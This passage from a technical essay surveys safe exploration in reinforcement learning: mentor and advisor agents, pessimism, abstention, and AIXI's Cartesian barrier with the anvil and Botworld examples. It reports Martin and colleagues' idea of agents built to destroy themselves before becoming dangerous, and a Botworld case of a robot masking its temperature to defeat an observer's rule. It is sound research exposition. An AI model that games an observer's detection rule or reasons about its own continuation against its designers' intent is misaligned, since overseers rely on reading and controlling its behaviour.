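Both priors have finite entropy, so the probability of deferring goes to zero for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does. By then Mentee can predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy, so it can compare the two and tell if the mentor's would be better. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee's value is therefore eventually at least as high as the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but we have to trust it not to cause the kind of harm we want to avoid.

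However, only the exploration is safe. According to the paper, Mentee may still destroy itself through poor generalization when it acts on its own beliefs. Suppose it faces the red button from the discussion of HeavenHell, which leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 forever. Mentee gives the good outcome a weight of 0.6, while the mentor knows that the button is deadly and never presses it. Mentee can learn that the mentor leaves the button alone, but it doesn't conclude that the button is dangerous, because its beliefs about the mentor are independent of its beliefs about the environment. It expects a reward of 0.6 per step from pressing the button and 0.5 from routine work, so it presses the button as soon as it acts for itself. The guarantee still holds, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over *from the same history*, and after the button has been pressed the mentor would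 get no reward either.

In the gridworld with traps, Mentee also outperformed its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on 6.7 per cent of its steps, give or take 2.5 points. The probability of deferring fell slowly, and each time the mentor moved it away from a reward dispenser, Mentee took a while to get back. The test favored Mentee in one respect, because Mentee assumed that the mentor picks at random from some set of directions in each cell, which is exactly how this mentor behaved.

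### An advisor who is safe and occasionally right

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee, which counts reward the agent has already lost and compares its performance with that of an optimal agent that knows the environment. However, the guarantee covers a much smaller class of environments (finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states) and requires a stricter condition on the advisor.

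The advisor must be *ε-sane*, which means that in every state it takes only actions that preserve the best achievable long-run value, so it never enters a trap, and it takes an action that is optimal in the long term with probability above $\varepsilon$. A sane advisor may still be very bad at the task. For example, in a bandit problem where every lever is safe, an advisor that pulls levers at random is sane. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would be safe, but it would earn the advisor's mediocre rewards forever.

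Each of the agent's hypotheses is a pair, made up of an environment and the way a sane advisor would behave in it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and follow its optimal policy for a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that is still under consideration. If the advisor might take this action in this state according to all of them, take it. Otherwise, delegate the step to the advisor.
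3. Update the beliefs on everything observed, including the advisor's choice, and discard any hypothesis whose probability has become too small.

This solves the yard and its mirror image in one step. Under one hypothesis a sane advisor goes left, and under the other it goes right, so neither action passes the check and the agent delegates. When the advisor goes left, the agent knows it is in the yard. The agent would also treat the advisor's reluctance to press the red button as evidence about the button, because the hypotheses link the two.

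The agent can surpass its advisor because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and from the rewards which of those are good. Suppose ten levers are safe, one of them gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the advisor picks among the ten at random. On average, the advisor pulls the good lever once in every ten delegations, so it earns 0.1 per step. After the agent has learned that this lever is safe and gives a reward of 1, the agent can pull it on every step. If the advisor never pulled the good lever, the agent could not learn that it was safe.

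The discount factor $\gamma$ sets a time scale $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret per step is at most of order $H^{-1/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$. If $H$ becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only tenfold. But the regret bound also depends on the number of hypotheses $N$, and it is uninformative unless $H$ is larger than about $N^6$. Ignoring other factors, this is a million steps for 10 hypotheses and $10^{12}$ steps for 100. The designers must also choose the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

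If an advisor is only almost sane, the agent can learn to take a dangerous action much more often than the advisor does. Suppose the advisor takes a dangerous shortcut on 1 visit in 1,000. If the agent's hypotheses all describe sane advisors, a single demonstration can convince the agent that the shortcut is safe. If the shortcut also looks profitable, the agent will then take it on every visit.

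### Asking for help when no situation repeats

If there are finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask for advice about each one, but a surgeon or a driver never sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore allow infinitely many states, each described by $n$ numbers, and assume that advice carries over between similar states.

They call this assumption *local generalization*. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. Then for any two states,

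$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert ,$$

where $L$ is a constant. If the agent is in $s$ and does what the mentor did in $s'$, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. In one of their examples, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray are likely to carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two spots would have to be far apart in a suitable description, even though their sizes are close.

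The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, but it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The proof builds the algorithm in three steps, each reducing a harder problem to an easier one.

**From full feedback to occasional questions.** Standard algorithms that see the mentor's action after every guess can learn to predict it with only about $\log T$ errors in $T$ steps. If the agent asks for the mentor's action on only $k$ randomly chosen steps, the number of errors grows by a factor of $T/k$.

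**From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.** Before taking a predicted action, the agent checks whether the mentor took that same action in a state within distance $\epsilon$ where the agent had asked for help. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks for help and copies the mentor. A wrong prediction then adds at most $L\epsilon$ to the probability of catastrophe.

A bound on the added risk of catastrophe also bounds regret, with no change to the algorithm. Here a catastrophe is a step that takes the agent somewhere the mentor would have been less likely to go. At worst, the agent then loses all the remaining reward, so its total regret is at most $T+1$ times the added risk.

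The rate follows from the choice of $k$ and $\epsilon$. Plaut and colleagues set $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\epsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, there are $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$ prediction errors, and the risk they add is

$$T^{1/(2n+2)} \times T^{-2/(2n+2)} = T^{-1/(2n+2)} .$$

This goes to zero as the horizon grows. Multiplying by $T$ gives a regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions is of the same order. Both are sublinear, so the agent becomes self-sufficient while its average loss vanishes. But the exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is very small:

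| Numbers describing a state, $n$ | Exponent | $T^{\text{exponent}}$ as a share of $T$ = 1 million | Horizon at which the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | $10^{4}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | $10^{6}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

An agent that has to cover a hundred-dimensional space with questions will keep asking for nearly its whole lifetime. Irreversibility may not be the cause, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a bound with the same exponent in 2012 for problems with infinitely many states and no permanent mistakes. An initial set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

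Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that ends up in hell while its mentor is in heaven therefore has a regret of $T-1$, whereas Mentee's guarantee would still hold. But the agent never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can't find out where the mentor goes wrong and learn to do better. If the mentor walks into the pit and the agent follows, the agent has zero regret.

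In practice, it is hard to know which situations are similar. The agent must measure exactly how far the current state is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or have an explicit description of its states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. If the detector classifies a dangerous state as familiar, the agent doesn't ask for help.

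### Planning for the worst

Someone who explores alone can at least be careful. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which they describe in the 2020 paper, ranks its models of the environment by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi ,$$

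where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has kept. The agent picks the plan whose worst result among these models is best.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.3. The agent is 99 per cent sure that lever B always gives a reward of 1, but assigns 1 per cent probability to the first pull of B ending all reward. AIXI with these beliefs would pull B. With $\beta = 0.95$ the pessimistic agent would too, because the first model's probability alone exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.995$ it has to consider both models, so it pulls A because B is worth 0 in the worst case.

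On its own, the agent would pull A forever, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. On every step, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and works out how much reward that mentor would get in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to always pull A or always pull B, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then has about a 17 per cent chance of deferring on each step. If the mentor pulls B and gets a reward, this refutes the fatal model and the agent pulls B from then on. If the mentor pulls A, the agent has no further reason to defer.

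As with Mentee, the pessimistic agent's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and its value ends up at least as high as the mentor's. The pessimistic agent also has a safety guarantee. For any event in a chosen complexity class, the designers can set up the class of models and choose $\beta$ so that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. They can do this even if they can't describe the event.

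Pessimism helps here because the agent can take into account a model that agrees with the true environment until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Like the threat in a dogmatic prior, this model keeps its weight relative to the truth as long as the event hasn't happened. But here the agent is meant to fear the event, and the mentor can remove that fear by causing the event and still getting rewards above 0. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards never fall to 0, although the agent doesn't know this, so it can always fear something worse than what would really happen.

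The guarantee applies to any unprecedented event, whether harmful or useful, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new disaster will also leave every new kind of success to its mentor. The necessary $\beta$ depends on the event, so designers who can't describe what they fear have to guess how much pessimism is enough. In experiments from 2003 that Cohen and Hutter cite, Gaskett found that extremely pessimistic agents, which planned for the worst conceivable outcome, did more harm than good.

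### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always choose to do nothing. On each step the agent sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers. It can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work at $x=0$, which represents a perfectly familiar input. Its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so inputs farther from 0 can be more dangerous. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing.

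If the inputs' average distance from 0 is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret from that step alone. This is a problem for standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every action once.

The other result concerns inputs that are all very far away. Suppose $L=1$ and an agent lives for 1,000 steps, with every input at distance 1,000. In one world committing always gives a reward of 1, and in another it gives $1 - 1{,}000 = -999$ at this distance. An agent that never commits loses 1,000 points in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. As with the red button, an agent can't tell the worlds apart until it commits, so every agent has an expected regret of about 500 or more in one of them.

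Their algorithm draws a boundary at distance $\ln T$ and always abstains beyond it. Inside, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. For a million steps and $L=1$, the boundary is at 13.8, so a single experiment costs about 14 points at most. This is affordable over a million steps. The expected regret is at most of order

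$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot P\big(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\big),$$

if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The last term is what the agent may lose by abstaining beyond the boundary. Both terms are sublinear, but the logarithms are expensive. Without constants, the first term falls below $T$ at about 25 million steps for $n=1$ and at about $10^{20}$ steps for $n=2$.

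The agent must know $L$, because if the true value is larger than it assumes, its experiments can lose more than it planned for. Doing nothing must also be safe, which isn't the case for a surgeon halfway through an operation. Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is strictly permanent. A loss of a million points is ruinous over a million steps but negligible over a trillion. Their bound doesn't cover a pit the agent can never leave, because the loss from it keeps growing for as long as the agent lives.

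### What caution cost in a trap bandit

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of caution. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. An agent averages over the possibilities, as a Bayesian does, when it has reasonable probabilities for them. Otherwise, it keeps a set of possibilities and plans for the worst one.

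Their bandit has two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is the only thing it has to learn. In a risky world, the better lever is also a trap that occasionally gives −1,000. The reported results fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of that loss on each pull of the trapped lever. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which lever is better, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have probabilities for both.

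| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
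| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one that was 99 per cent sure its world was safe. The overconfident Bayesian couldn't correct its mistake in time, because the trapped lever looks better until it produces a catastrophe. The test is rather extreme, because that Bayesian's prior was almost as wrong as it could be.

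When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept to the worse lever and had about 100 times the median regret of the greedy Bayesian. As a rough estimate from the medians, caution lowers regret by about 600 points in a risky world and raises it by about 39 in a safe one, compared with a greedy Bayesian whose prior for a risky world is 1 per cent. If 1 world in 100 is risky, caution prevents about 6 points of regret per run on average and adds about 39. The two balance when about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. But to judge whether the share of risky worlds is above or below this figure, we need the kind of probability that the infra-Bayesian agent was supposed to do without.

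### Where the missing information comes from

If Kosoy is right that traps can't be overcome without prior knowledge, each of these methods must get information from somewhere other than the agent's own trials. HeavenHell is a convenient test because the agent lacks only one bit of information.

| Method | What happens in HeavenHell | Source of the missing bit |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable errors | the assumption excludes both worlds | none needed |
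| Known safety constraint | the agent avoids hell | the designers |
| Mentee | it may guess before it defers | the mentor, if it defers in time |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | it delegates the first step | the advisor |
| Plaut and colleagues' algorithm | it asks, since no earlier state is similar | the mentor |
| Pessimistic agent, with both worlds in its set | it defers, since its worst-case value is 0 | the mentor |
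| Abstention | the assumption of a safe option excludes both worlds | none needed |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | tossing a fair coin is its best policy | none, so it guesses |

The claim is right in the sense that no method can find the bit without outside help, as the impossibility proof shows. Without that help, a method either rules the problem out by assumption or guesses.

However, designers can use the same algorithm in different environments. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is the same whether the mentor is a surgeon or a driver. The agent learns what is dangerous in a particular environment while it is working, from someone who may not be able to put that knowledge into words. Designers must still be right in advance about something more general: which policies the mentor might be following, which situations count as similar, or how an advisor's behavior relates to danger. These assumptions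 can also fail, and the mentor may not notice when they do.

Pessimism can't replace these assumptions, because it only works with a restricted set of possibilities. An agent that planned for the worst among *all* computable environments that fit its history would have to treat every action as possibly fatal on the next step, even doing nothing or repeating an action it has taken a million times. Every policy would then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this by ignoring the least probable models, so its caution depends on its prior.

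Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent could also learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, which their model leaves out. For example, someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. An agent could learn this way without a mentor if the dangers in its environment tend to cause recoverable harm before they cause permanent harm.

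## How the Cartesian barrier changes what counts as reasonable action

In the traps described so far, the agent stays intact. An agent in the pit still receives percepts and chooses actions, although no action helps. A physical machine can also damage the part of itself that chooses actions. AIXI's mathematics cannot represent this damage, because it puts the agent's reasoning outside the environment. This assumption is called the Cartesian barrier, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world.

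### What the barrier assumes

Write $\nu^\pi(h)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ together produce the history $h = a_1e_1\dots a_te_t$. In Hutter's framework,

$$\nu^\pi(h) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

The policy $\pi$ supplies each action and the environment supplies each percept. The environment can affect later actions only by adding percepts to the history that $\pi$ takes as input, and $\pi$ is the same function at every step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the policy as "fixed and not overwritten" by anything in the environment, although the agent's actions can adapt to what it perceives. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

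Damage to the agent's processor would replace $\pi$ with some other policy $\pi'$ from then on. AIXI's formula doesn't allow for this, because it contains a maximum for every later action. When AIXI evaluates a plan, it therefore assumes that it will make each later choice as well as its information then permits, even after something has crushed the machine it runs on.

AIXI can't discover its own place in the world by finding the program that best predicts its percepts, because its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains AIXI. Suppose an environment contained a second copy of AIXI and showed the copy's actions on a screen. A program that simulated this environment exactly would also compute AIXI's actions, and no program can do that. A program can approximate the probabilities of every environment in AIXI's class from below, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability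 of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, so the class excludes this environment. Wyeth and Hutter explain that AIXI falls outside its own class because it maximizes over the distribution it uses for prediction instead of drawing its actions from it, and maximizing is harder to compute.

AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, could in principle be part of a simulated world, but it still chooses its actions as if it were separate from its environment.

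### Fatal errors and altered agents

Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) is a post about agents that don't regard their own thinking as physical. A commenter, V_V, argued that people were conflating two problems: how to learn in an unknown environment where some errors are fatal, and how to make decisions when an action may modify the agent.

V_V doubted that the problem of fatal errors has a general solution without supervision or prior knowledge of the particular environment. HeavenHell supports this doubt. The problem of modification seemed easier to V_V. AIXI can't model changes to itself because it is incomputable, but a computable agent could represent itself as part of its environment. V_V tentatively suggested Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites its own code when it can prove the change is an improvement.

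The distinction is useful because each problem can occur without the other. The agent in HeavenHell lacks one bit of information, but nothing interferes with its reasoning. Conversely, an agent can know the exact probability that an action will damage it and still make the wrong decision if it assumes that the damage can't affect its later choices.

### Opening the casing

In an invented example, a robot can open its own casing to take out a part worth 0.02 to it. If the robot keeps choosing its actions as it does now, the rest of its future is worth 0.80. Opening the casing has a 10 per cent chance of short-circuiting the processor. The robot would then keep acting, but badly, and its future would be worth 0.20.

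A dualist, meaning an agent that reasons behind the Cartesian barrier, expects its later choices to stay the same whatever happens inside the casing. It computes

$$0.02 + 0.80 = 0.82 .$$

This is more than the 0.80 it expects from leaving the casing closed, so it opens it. An embedded agent, which knows that the processor makes its choices, computes

$$0.02 + 0.9\times 0.80 + 0.1\times 0.20 = 0.76 ,$$

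and leaves the casing closed. The two agents can agree on all the physical facts, including the 10 per cent chance of a short circuit. They disagree about whether the short circuit affects the agent's later choices.

Each calculation is right under its own assumption. If a person in another room were steering the robot by radio and the processor in the casing were only a spare, opening the casing would be worth 0.82, and the embedded agent would lose 0.02 by leaving it closed. If the processor does the choosing, the dualist loses 0.04 by opening the casing. With these values, an embedded agent should open it only if the risk of a short circuit is below 1 in 30.

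If AIXI believed that the short circuit would end all reward, it would compute $0.02 + 0.9\times0.80 = 0.74$ and leave the casing closed. It can easily represent "reward is zero from now on" because this is a rule about percepts, but it can't directly represent "my later choices will be made differently", which is a statement about the policy.

It can, however, represent something with the same effect on its rewards. In another discussion, V_V pointed out that AIXI's class contains environments that obey the agent's actions up to some event and then ignore them, while another program takes over the robot's body. Suppose the dualist gives weight $q$ to an environment in which the short circuit has this effect, and the rest to environments that always obey it. Opening the casing is then worth

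$$0.82 - 0.06\,q .$$

The dualist leaves the casing closed if $q$ is above ⅓. So it can still take the right action, but only by relying on a false account of what happens, in which it keeps choosing well but its actions stop having any effect.

Other participants doubted that AIXI would give such hypotheses enough weight. The program that takes over has to be computable, so it can't be AIXI. If it has to imitate AIXI closely, the hypothesis needs a long description and so has a low prior weight. This objection is weaker for damage than for improvement, because a broken machine may be much easier to describe than a working one. But until the agent opens the casing, an environment that will stop responding to its actions can produce the same percepts as one that won't, so the evidence may arrive only after the modification, when it is too late to use. V_V agreed that this was difficult and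 blamed the lack of ergodicity. The Cartesian barrier and the lack of ergodicity are separate problems in principle, but an agent that could safely damage itself a few times would have a much better chance of learning what damage does.

### The anvil problem

In the best-known version of this criticism, *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that if AIXI controlled a robot, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Even if it had watched anvils crush many other computers and learned that crushed computers stop working, it wouldn't infer that the anvil would end its own choices, because it doesn't attribute its next action to any computer.

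A commenter defended AIXI by describing one of its hypotheses, a detailed physical simulation that includes the robot's camera, its motors and an approximation of its processor. With this hypothesis, AIXI should be able to learn that its decisions have no effect if the motors break. The commenter later realized that the simulation supplies AIXI's formula with one percept at a time, and the formula, not the simulation, produces the next action. The simulated physics therefore determines the signal on the wire into the processor but not the signal on the wire out of it. Even if a simulated laser cut the processor in half, the output wire would still carry whatever action the formula had produced.

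The commenter then wondered whether the definition could be read so that the simulation also determined the output. In Hutter's standard definition, though, the environment takes the actions as given, so an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts is a different model.

*The Problem with AIXI* considers attaching a scanner that reports the state of AIXI*tl*'s transistors, so that the agent can learn how its computations correspond to its physical parts. Bensinger thinks that even with a detailed and accurate model of its hardware, an agent behind the barrier might not recognize what serious damage or an upgrade would mean for it. In the casing example, the scanner would improve the estimate of the 10 per cent risk without changing the dualist's answer of 0.82.

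Another proposal is to change the agent's rewards rather than its beliefs. In a dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*, a character named Xia suggests lowering AIXI's reward slightly as it starts to lift the anvil, and rewarding it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. The agent would learn to avoid danger without understanding death. Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning until it is too late, and that this training teaches the agent what its programmers think is deadly rather than what is.

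Several readers answered that this is true of every learner, since children also have to rely on instinct or on what their parents believe to be dangerous. An anonymous specialist on AIXI likewise argued that any learning agent, including a human, may drop the anvil before learning that doing so is bad, whether or not it knows its own algorithm.

The specialist's answer is correct for an agent with no relevant experience, since no agent can know from the start what anvils do. But an embedded agent that had seen enough crushed computers, and knew that it was itself a computer, could infer the danger without testing it. AIXI may have the same evidence and still fail to infer this. The answer addresses the problem of fatal errors but not that of modification.

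### When the agent's own computation matters

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devised a game that isolates the second problem. It is set in Botworld, a simulated grid in which every robot runs on a simple computer that other robots can inspect. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega carries cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade only if Rob first commits itself by storing a particular program in the first eight registers of its computer. The program has to make it obvious that Rob will drop its cargo on the next step. The game lasts five steps, just enough for Rob to approach Omega, make the commitment, drop its cargo, pick up Omega's and return home.

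A small program written for this game wins easily. But if Rob runs AIXI*tl*, he never gets the \$100, not even by accident, however many times the game is repeated. This is because AIXI*tl* controls only the register that holds Rob's next action. To satisfy Omega, it would have to replace the contents of the other registers, which hold AIXI*tl* itself.

One commenter said the problem was the wiring, and that AIXI*tl* could make the commitment if we connected its output to its program registers. Soares replied that the machine might no longer be AIXI*tl* after its first step, so we couldn't use theorems about AIXI*tl* to predict its behavior. Others thought that such a machine would start without knowing its own design and would probably overwrite itself with something useless.

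Another commenter proposed a safer arrangement in which AIXI*tl* runs on a virtual machine and outputs a temporary program for the robot. The robot runs this program until it finishes and then reloads AIXI*tl* from a backup. From inside the barrier, the temporary program is an unusually complicated action. The arrangement would let AIXI*tl* change the registers, but as the commenter conceded, AIXI*tl* wouldn't understand that it could die, and something in the environment could still interfere with the backup. For example, Omega might insist that the register holding the backup be empty.

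Soares also described a more physical game. If Rob and Omega both cooperate, each gets 2 points. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative Omega, but has to do a long calculation to find out how. If Omega defects, both get 1. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if the processor has heated up. An intelligent agent should avoid long calculations and take the 2 points. AIXI*tl* runs through a vast number of programs at every step and can't pause to cool down, so it gets 1.

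One reader suggested that Rob could stay hot in every round while mostly cooperating, so that Omega could no longer infer anything from Rob's temperature. This might work against an Omega that adapts, but not against one that has committed to its rule. Another reader objected that a human would also fail these games, since people can't rewrite their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat. Soares answered that an ideal agent should win even if humans can't.

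The games show that AIXI*tl* isn't the best program of its size to put inside a robot. They are weaker evidence of how well it reasons, because in both games the robot physically can't do what would help. The reader who brought up the human brain asked for an argument about what AIXI*tl* would *choose* to do.

A case that Soares raised in the discussion comes closer to this. A cosmic ray may flip a bit in the memory that holds AIXI*tl*'s prediction program. The agent might notice that the contents of this memory correlate with its predictions, but it wouldn't believe that changing the memory could change the predictions. If a shield were on sale, the agent could take the right action and buy it, but it would see no reason to spend even a penny.

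AIXI could learn to use the shield if bit flips had repeatedly led to lower rewards. Soares thought that this would take a miraculous coincidence and that one could construct cases where it fails. That seems too strong for small, repeated damage. AIXI can represent a rule such as "reward tends to fall after radiation" as a fact about its environment, and can act on it without knowing why it holds. But it can't learn the rule this way if the first serious bit flip permanently disables it.

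### Souls, pain and rewards

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, according to his coauthor Cole Wyeth. Hutter argues that people have believed in immaterial souls for much of history, and that this false theory of the mind mostly didn't stop them from looking after their bodies. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* similarly argued that humans don't understand death any more deeply than AIXI does, since small children underestimate dangers and many adults expect an afterlife.

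The essayist Gwern countered that people don't protect themselves by reasoning alone. People who can't feel pain do things comparable to dropping an anvil on their own heads. Some go blind from poking themselves in the eye to see how others react, and some jump off roofs to impress their friends. Others walk on an injured foot until the sores turn septic and they lose the leg. So before we cite humans as proof that a dualist can stay safe, we would have to show that humans can stay safe without the ability to feel pain.

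Wyeth replied that AIXI could have pain too. A robot's builders have to decide where its rewards come from, and they could use sensors in its body to lower the reward when it is at risk of damage. The agent would receive these signals long before it understood them, and it would learn to avoid their causes as its model of the world improved. It would not need to be told what counts as its body. Without such signals, Wyeth thought, engineers would have to keep AIXI from harming itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware.

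Pain would work in the casing example. If opening the casing reduced the reward by 0.03, the dualist would compute $0.82 - 0.03 = 0.79$ and leave it closed. But the penalty is a fixed price, while the real cost depends on the risk. Suppose the robot puts on an antistatic glove that reduces the chance of a short circuit from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. An embedded agent would now compute

$$0.02 + 0.99\times 0.80 + 0.01\times 0.20 = 0.814$$

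and open the casing, whereas the dualist would still stay away. If the chance of a short circuit rose to 50 per cent and the part became worth 0.10, the dualist would open the casing and the embedded agent would not. To get the price right in every case, the designers would have to do the embedded agent's calculation for it.

Gwern's examples undermine the claim that humans are safe despite their dualism because they reason well. Wyeth accepts Hutter's conclusion for a different reason. A dualist can be safe if its rewards already reflect knowledge of the common dangers. Humans inherited this knowledge from ancestors, many of whose relatives died of those dangers. But such knowledge covers only dangers that were common enough or that the designers thought of.

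### Death as missing probability

AIXI does have a built-in way to represent its own end, which comes from a technical feature of its hypotheses. These are programs, and some programs produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can pick out all such programs, because it would have to solve the halting problem, so AIXI's class has to include them. The probabilities that such a hypothesis gives to the next percept can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call it a *semimeasure*, and the missing amount is the semimeasure loss:

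$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets this loss as the probability that the agent dies. A policy can choose an action only after the previous percept has arrived, so if the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again.

An agent that maximizes value provably treats missing probability, the chance that no percept arrives, exactly like the chance of falling into a trap where every reward is 0. To find the value of an action, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results. Outcomes without a percept add nothing to this sum, and neither do outcomes with reward 0. So if a hypothesis predicts a percept with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, the agent behaves as if it had a 10 per cent chance of never getting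 a reward again, even without an explicit concept of death.

This representation of death doesn't remove the barrier, because a program failing to produce another percept is a different event from an anvil landing on the processor. For example, a hypothesis might simulate the whole room. The simulated room would continue to exist after the anvil fell, and the program might then report a blank screen, a constant reward or nothing at all, depending on its code. Wyeth considers it unclear whether AIXI would expect its percepts to end when its body is destroyed, though he thinks it would under some conditions.

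### Why shifting the rewards reverses the agent's attitude to death

In ordinary decision problems, subtracting 1 from every possible reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With missing probability, the ranking can change, because there is no reward to subtract from after the agent's death.

Let $S^\pi$ be the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on steps when the agent is still alive, on average, if it follows $\pi$. If we subtract $c$ from every reward, the value of the policy becomes

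$$V^\pi - c\,S^\pi .$$

The shift penalizes staying alive. Suppose an agent on a cliff receives a reward of 0.7 per step while it stays there and is certain to die if it jumps. Staying has $V = 0.7$ and $S = 1$, and jumping has $V = S = 0$.

| Range of rewards | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0 | stay |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | stay |
| −1 to 0 | −0.3 | 0 | jump |

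Martin and colleagues prove the general versions for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards can't be negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as another action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0, even though the agent's preferences among the lives it might lead can be identical in both cases.

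Designers can prevent the reversal by adding death to the environment as an explicit state with its own reward. Subtracting 1 from all rewards then also lowers the reward for death from 0 to −1, and the agent on the cliff stays where it is. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might instead use the reversal. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, before it could become a danger to people. They admit that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design challenge.

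### What an agent learns by surviving

An agent that doesn't know its environment also has to estimate how likely it is to die. Martin and colleagues compare two hypotheses that make the same predictions except about death. In a risky environment $\mu$, the probabilities of the agent's possible next observations add to less than 1, and the difference is the probability of death. Its safe counterpart $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ scales these probabilities up so that they add to 1. Each time the agent survives a risk, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ gains weight relative to $\mu$, and nothing the agent observes can reverse this, because the only event that favors $\mu$ is the agent's death.

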